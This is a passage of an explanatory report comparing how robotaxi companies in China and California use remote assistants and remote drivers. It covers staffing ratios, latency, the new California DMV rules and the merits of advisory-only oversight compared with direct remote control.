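| Pony.ai | None in normal work, emergency function unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo | Short move onto the shoulder, never used in service by February 2026 | 3 km/h |
| WeRide | Short moves in an emergency, according to a second-hand account | 5 km/h |
| Tesla | Last resort after other methods fail | 16 km/h |
| Baidu | Usual way of rescuing a stuck car | Unclear |

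"Advisory-only" therefore fairly describes Zoox and nearly fits Waymo, but it does not fit Tesla. Even Tesla's speed limit is low. At that limit, a car moves about 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, compared with 25 centimetres at Waymo's limit.

### No national standard for remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate. He also said he was writing a bill to strictly limit the use of remote operators.

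The federal government has set terms for the remote staff of one company, Zoox. The company's NHTSA exemption expressly permits its remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Zoox's letter contains no maximum number of cars per remote worker.

Zoox also said that, instead of using a fixed ratio, it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This suits the work better than a fixed limit because ten cars in a snowstorm may need more help than 40 on a quiet afternoon. However, Zoox chooses the threshold, and outsiders cannot check whether it is safe.

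### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed new rules in April 2025 and revised them in December and again in January 2026. The rules were finalized on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

California's rules distinguish a "remote driver", who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a "remote assistant", who gives the car information, advice or a new goal. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), officials revised both definitions to match SAE International's after companies complained that the originals did not reflect industry practice. China's national staffing clause uses one title, "remote safety officer", for people who may do either job.

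The detailed requirements below come from California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years, valid for the type of vehicle | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No specific conditions |
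| Training | Certification for each driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Staffing | Company describes how it assigns people and manages fatigue | Company describes how it decides how many agents it needs at a given time |
| Maximum cars per person | None | None |

The draft requires assistants to hold a valid licence but does not say it must be American. Waymo's agents in the Philippines have Philippine licences, which Markey's office considers inadequate because road rules differ. Waymo trains them on local American rules, though that training is harder for outsiders to judge than a state driving test.

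The draft also requires assistants in California to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, even if they otherwise only give the car advice. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies the remote-staff requirements to commercial services as well as tests.

From July 2026, California's draft rules require a company to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation. When officials order cars to leave an area, the company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. These deadlines make severe understaffing harder, but a company could meet the 30-second deadline with a small telephone team while other cars waited much longer for driving advice.

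The California DMV requires a company applying to run driverless cars to describe what happens if the connection between car and remote assistant fails. The company's safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe, must also include the average and maximum delay between the two and evidence that the service can cope with them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that officials can restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds when public safety requires it. They could therefore respond to a company's poor remote support by reducing its fleet, much as a Chinese city can through its permits.

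### Remote driving and remote advice compared

Baidu and Waymo provide the clearest contrast, although neither represents every company in its country.

| | Baidu in China | Waymo in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who may move the car | The software or a remote officer with vehicle-like controls | The software, apart from the tool for creeping onto the shoulder |
| What happens if the connection fails | The remote officer cannot help, and the software has to stop the car safely | The software can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, according to Waymo |
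| Limit on cars per person | Three under the national guidelines, which may not cover existing fleets, with different numbers in some cities | None |
| Reported staffing | No ratio that can be compared | About 43 cars in the fleet per agent on duty |
| Responsibility for traffic offences | Manufacturer or importer while the software drives, under a proposed law | Police notify the manufacturer when the software commits an offence |
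| Published intervention rate | None | None |

Chinese and American rules on traffic offences are more alike than their rules on staffing. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The notice covers offences committed while the automated system is driving, so an offence by a remote driver would seem to fall outside it and under ordinary traffic law. China's proposal leaves a similar gap for remote drivers.

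California's reporting rules treat the two kinds of rescue differently. Companies must report a "vehicle immobilization", meaning that a driverless car has stopped in a live lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Baidu would have to report such a rescue in California, but Waymo would not have to report a stop if its agent advised the software and the car then drove off by itself. The measure is useful for comparing failures of the driving software, but it understates how often cars need human help.

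Public information about mistakes is better in the United States. Federal investigators published a finding about a single incident involving a car and a school bus, while five months after the Wuhan outage, Baidu had not disclosed its cause. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote operations, including whether its agents' work counted as assistance. Such an audit is more convincing than a company's description alone, though it does not give the public an intervention rate.

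The United States has no common standard for working conditions, which vary widely between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. A typical shift at Tesla includes 7.5 hours of active work at the console. China's limit on cars per person does not prevent fatigue, and a similar limit would not prevent it at any of these companies.

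### The case for letting a person drive

A remote driver can free a car when its software cannot interpret the road. At roadworks, for example, a remote agent might see a worker waving the car through a gap and suggest a path that the software keeps rejecting. More advice would not help, but a person with direct control could move the car in a minute and spare the traffic behind it a long wait for a field crew. Tesla gives this reason for its own system, which it uses to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for emergency workers or company staff.

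The disadvantage of remote driving is that it depends on the network. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median delay is about 150 milliseconds in each direction for its American agents and 250 for those abroad. Even if an agent in the Philippines reacted instantly to a hazard, the braking command would reach the car about half a second after the hazard appeared. Waymo could not safely have these agents drive in traffic, but they can still give the car advice.

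Tesla's restrictions partly address this objection. The low speed limit, the connection check and the requirement that the car be nearly stationary when remote driving begins remove many of the dangers, and a stuck car usually needs to move only a short distance. The restrictions cannot help when there is no connection, as was probably the case in Wuhan.

### The case for advice alone

In an advisory system, the software drives throughout, so a lost connection never leaves a moving car without a driver. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by leaving the motorway and stopping. The design also gives attackers fewer ways in, as Pony.ai argues about its own system. Short delays matter less too, so a company can move work between distant centres when one fails.

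Markey's office replies that a car that pulls over when it loses contact still depends on its remote staff. The car does need them to complete the trip, but this does not mean it needs them to avoid a collision. The distinction matters for safety as long as the car can reach a suitable place to stop. Smith similarly argues that a Waymo car would arguably belong at Level 3 automation if it simply paused in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

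Waymo's cars blocked intersections in San Francisco during a blackout that disabled traffic signals, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A remote agent who gives the cars advice does not have to prevent collisions, but someone still has to get stopped cars moving. A fleet with 43 cars per agent has little spare capacity when many cars need help at once.

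The two approaches can be combined. Software that brings a car to a safe stop without help provides the basic protection, and if advice then fails and the connection is good, a remote operator can drive the car slowly to clear the road. This seems better than either unrestricted remote driving or a complete ban on direct control. The main risk is that a company comes to rely on emergency remote driving because it costs less than improving the software, so regulators would need to know how often staff use it.

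### Where Pony.ai and WeRide fit

Pony.ai's approach is much closer to Waymo's than to Baidu's. Its assistants guide the software without directly controlling the car, and its reported ratio of 20 cars per assistant is closer to Waymo's staffing than to the Chinese limit. Unlike Waymo, however, Pony.ai says its assistants monitor their cars. If each assistant really watches all 20, the job is harder than that of Waymo's agents.

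WeRide also seems closer to Waymo, though the evidence is weaker. It calls its service remote assistance, and the reported 5 km/h limit on its emergency console is only slightly higher than the limit on Waymo's tool. Shanghai's draft rules would move both Chinese companies closer to Baidu's method by requiring remote control as well as assistance. California would let them offer only advice, as long as their staff could also stop the cars.
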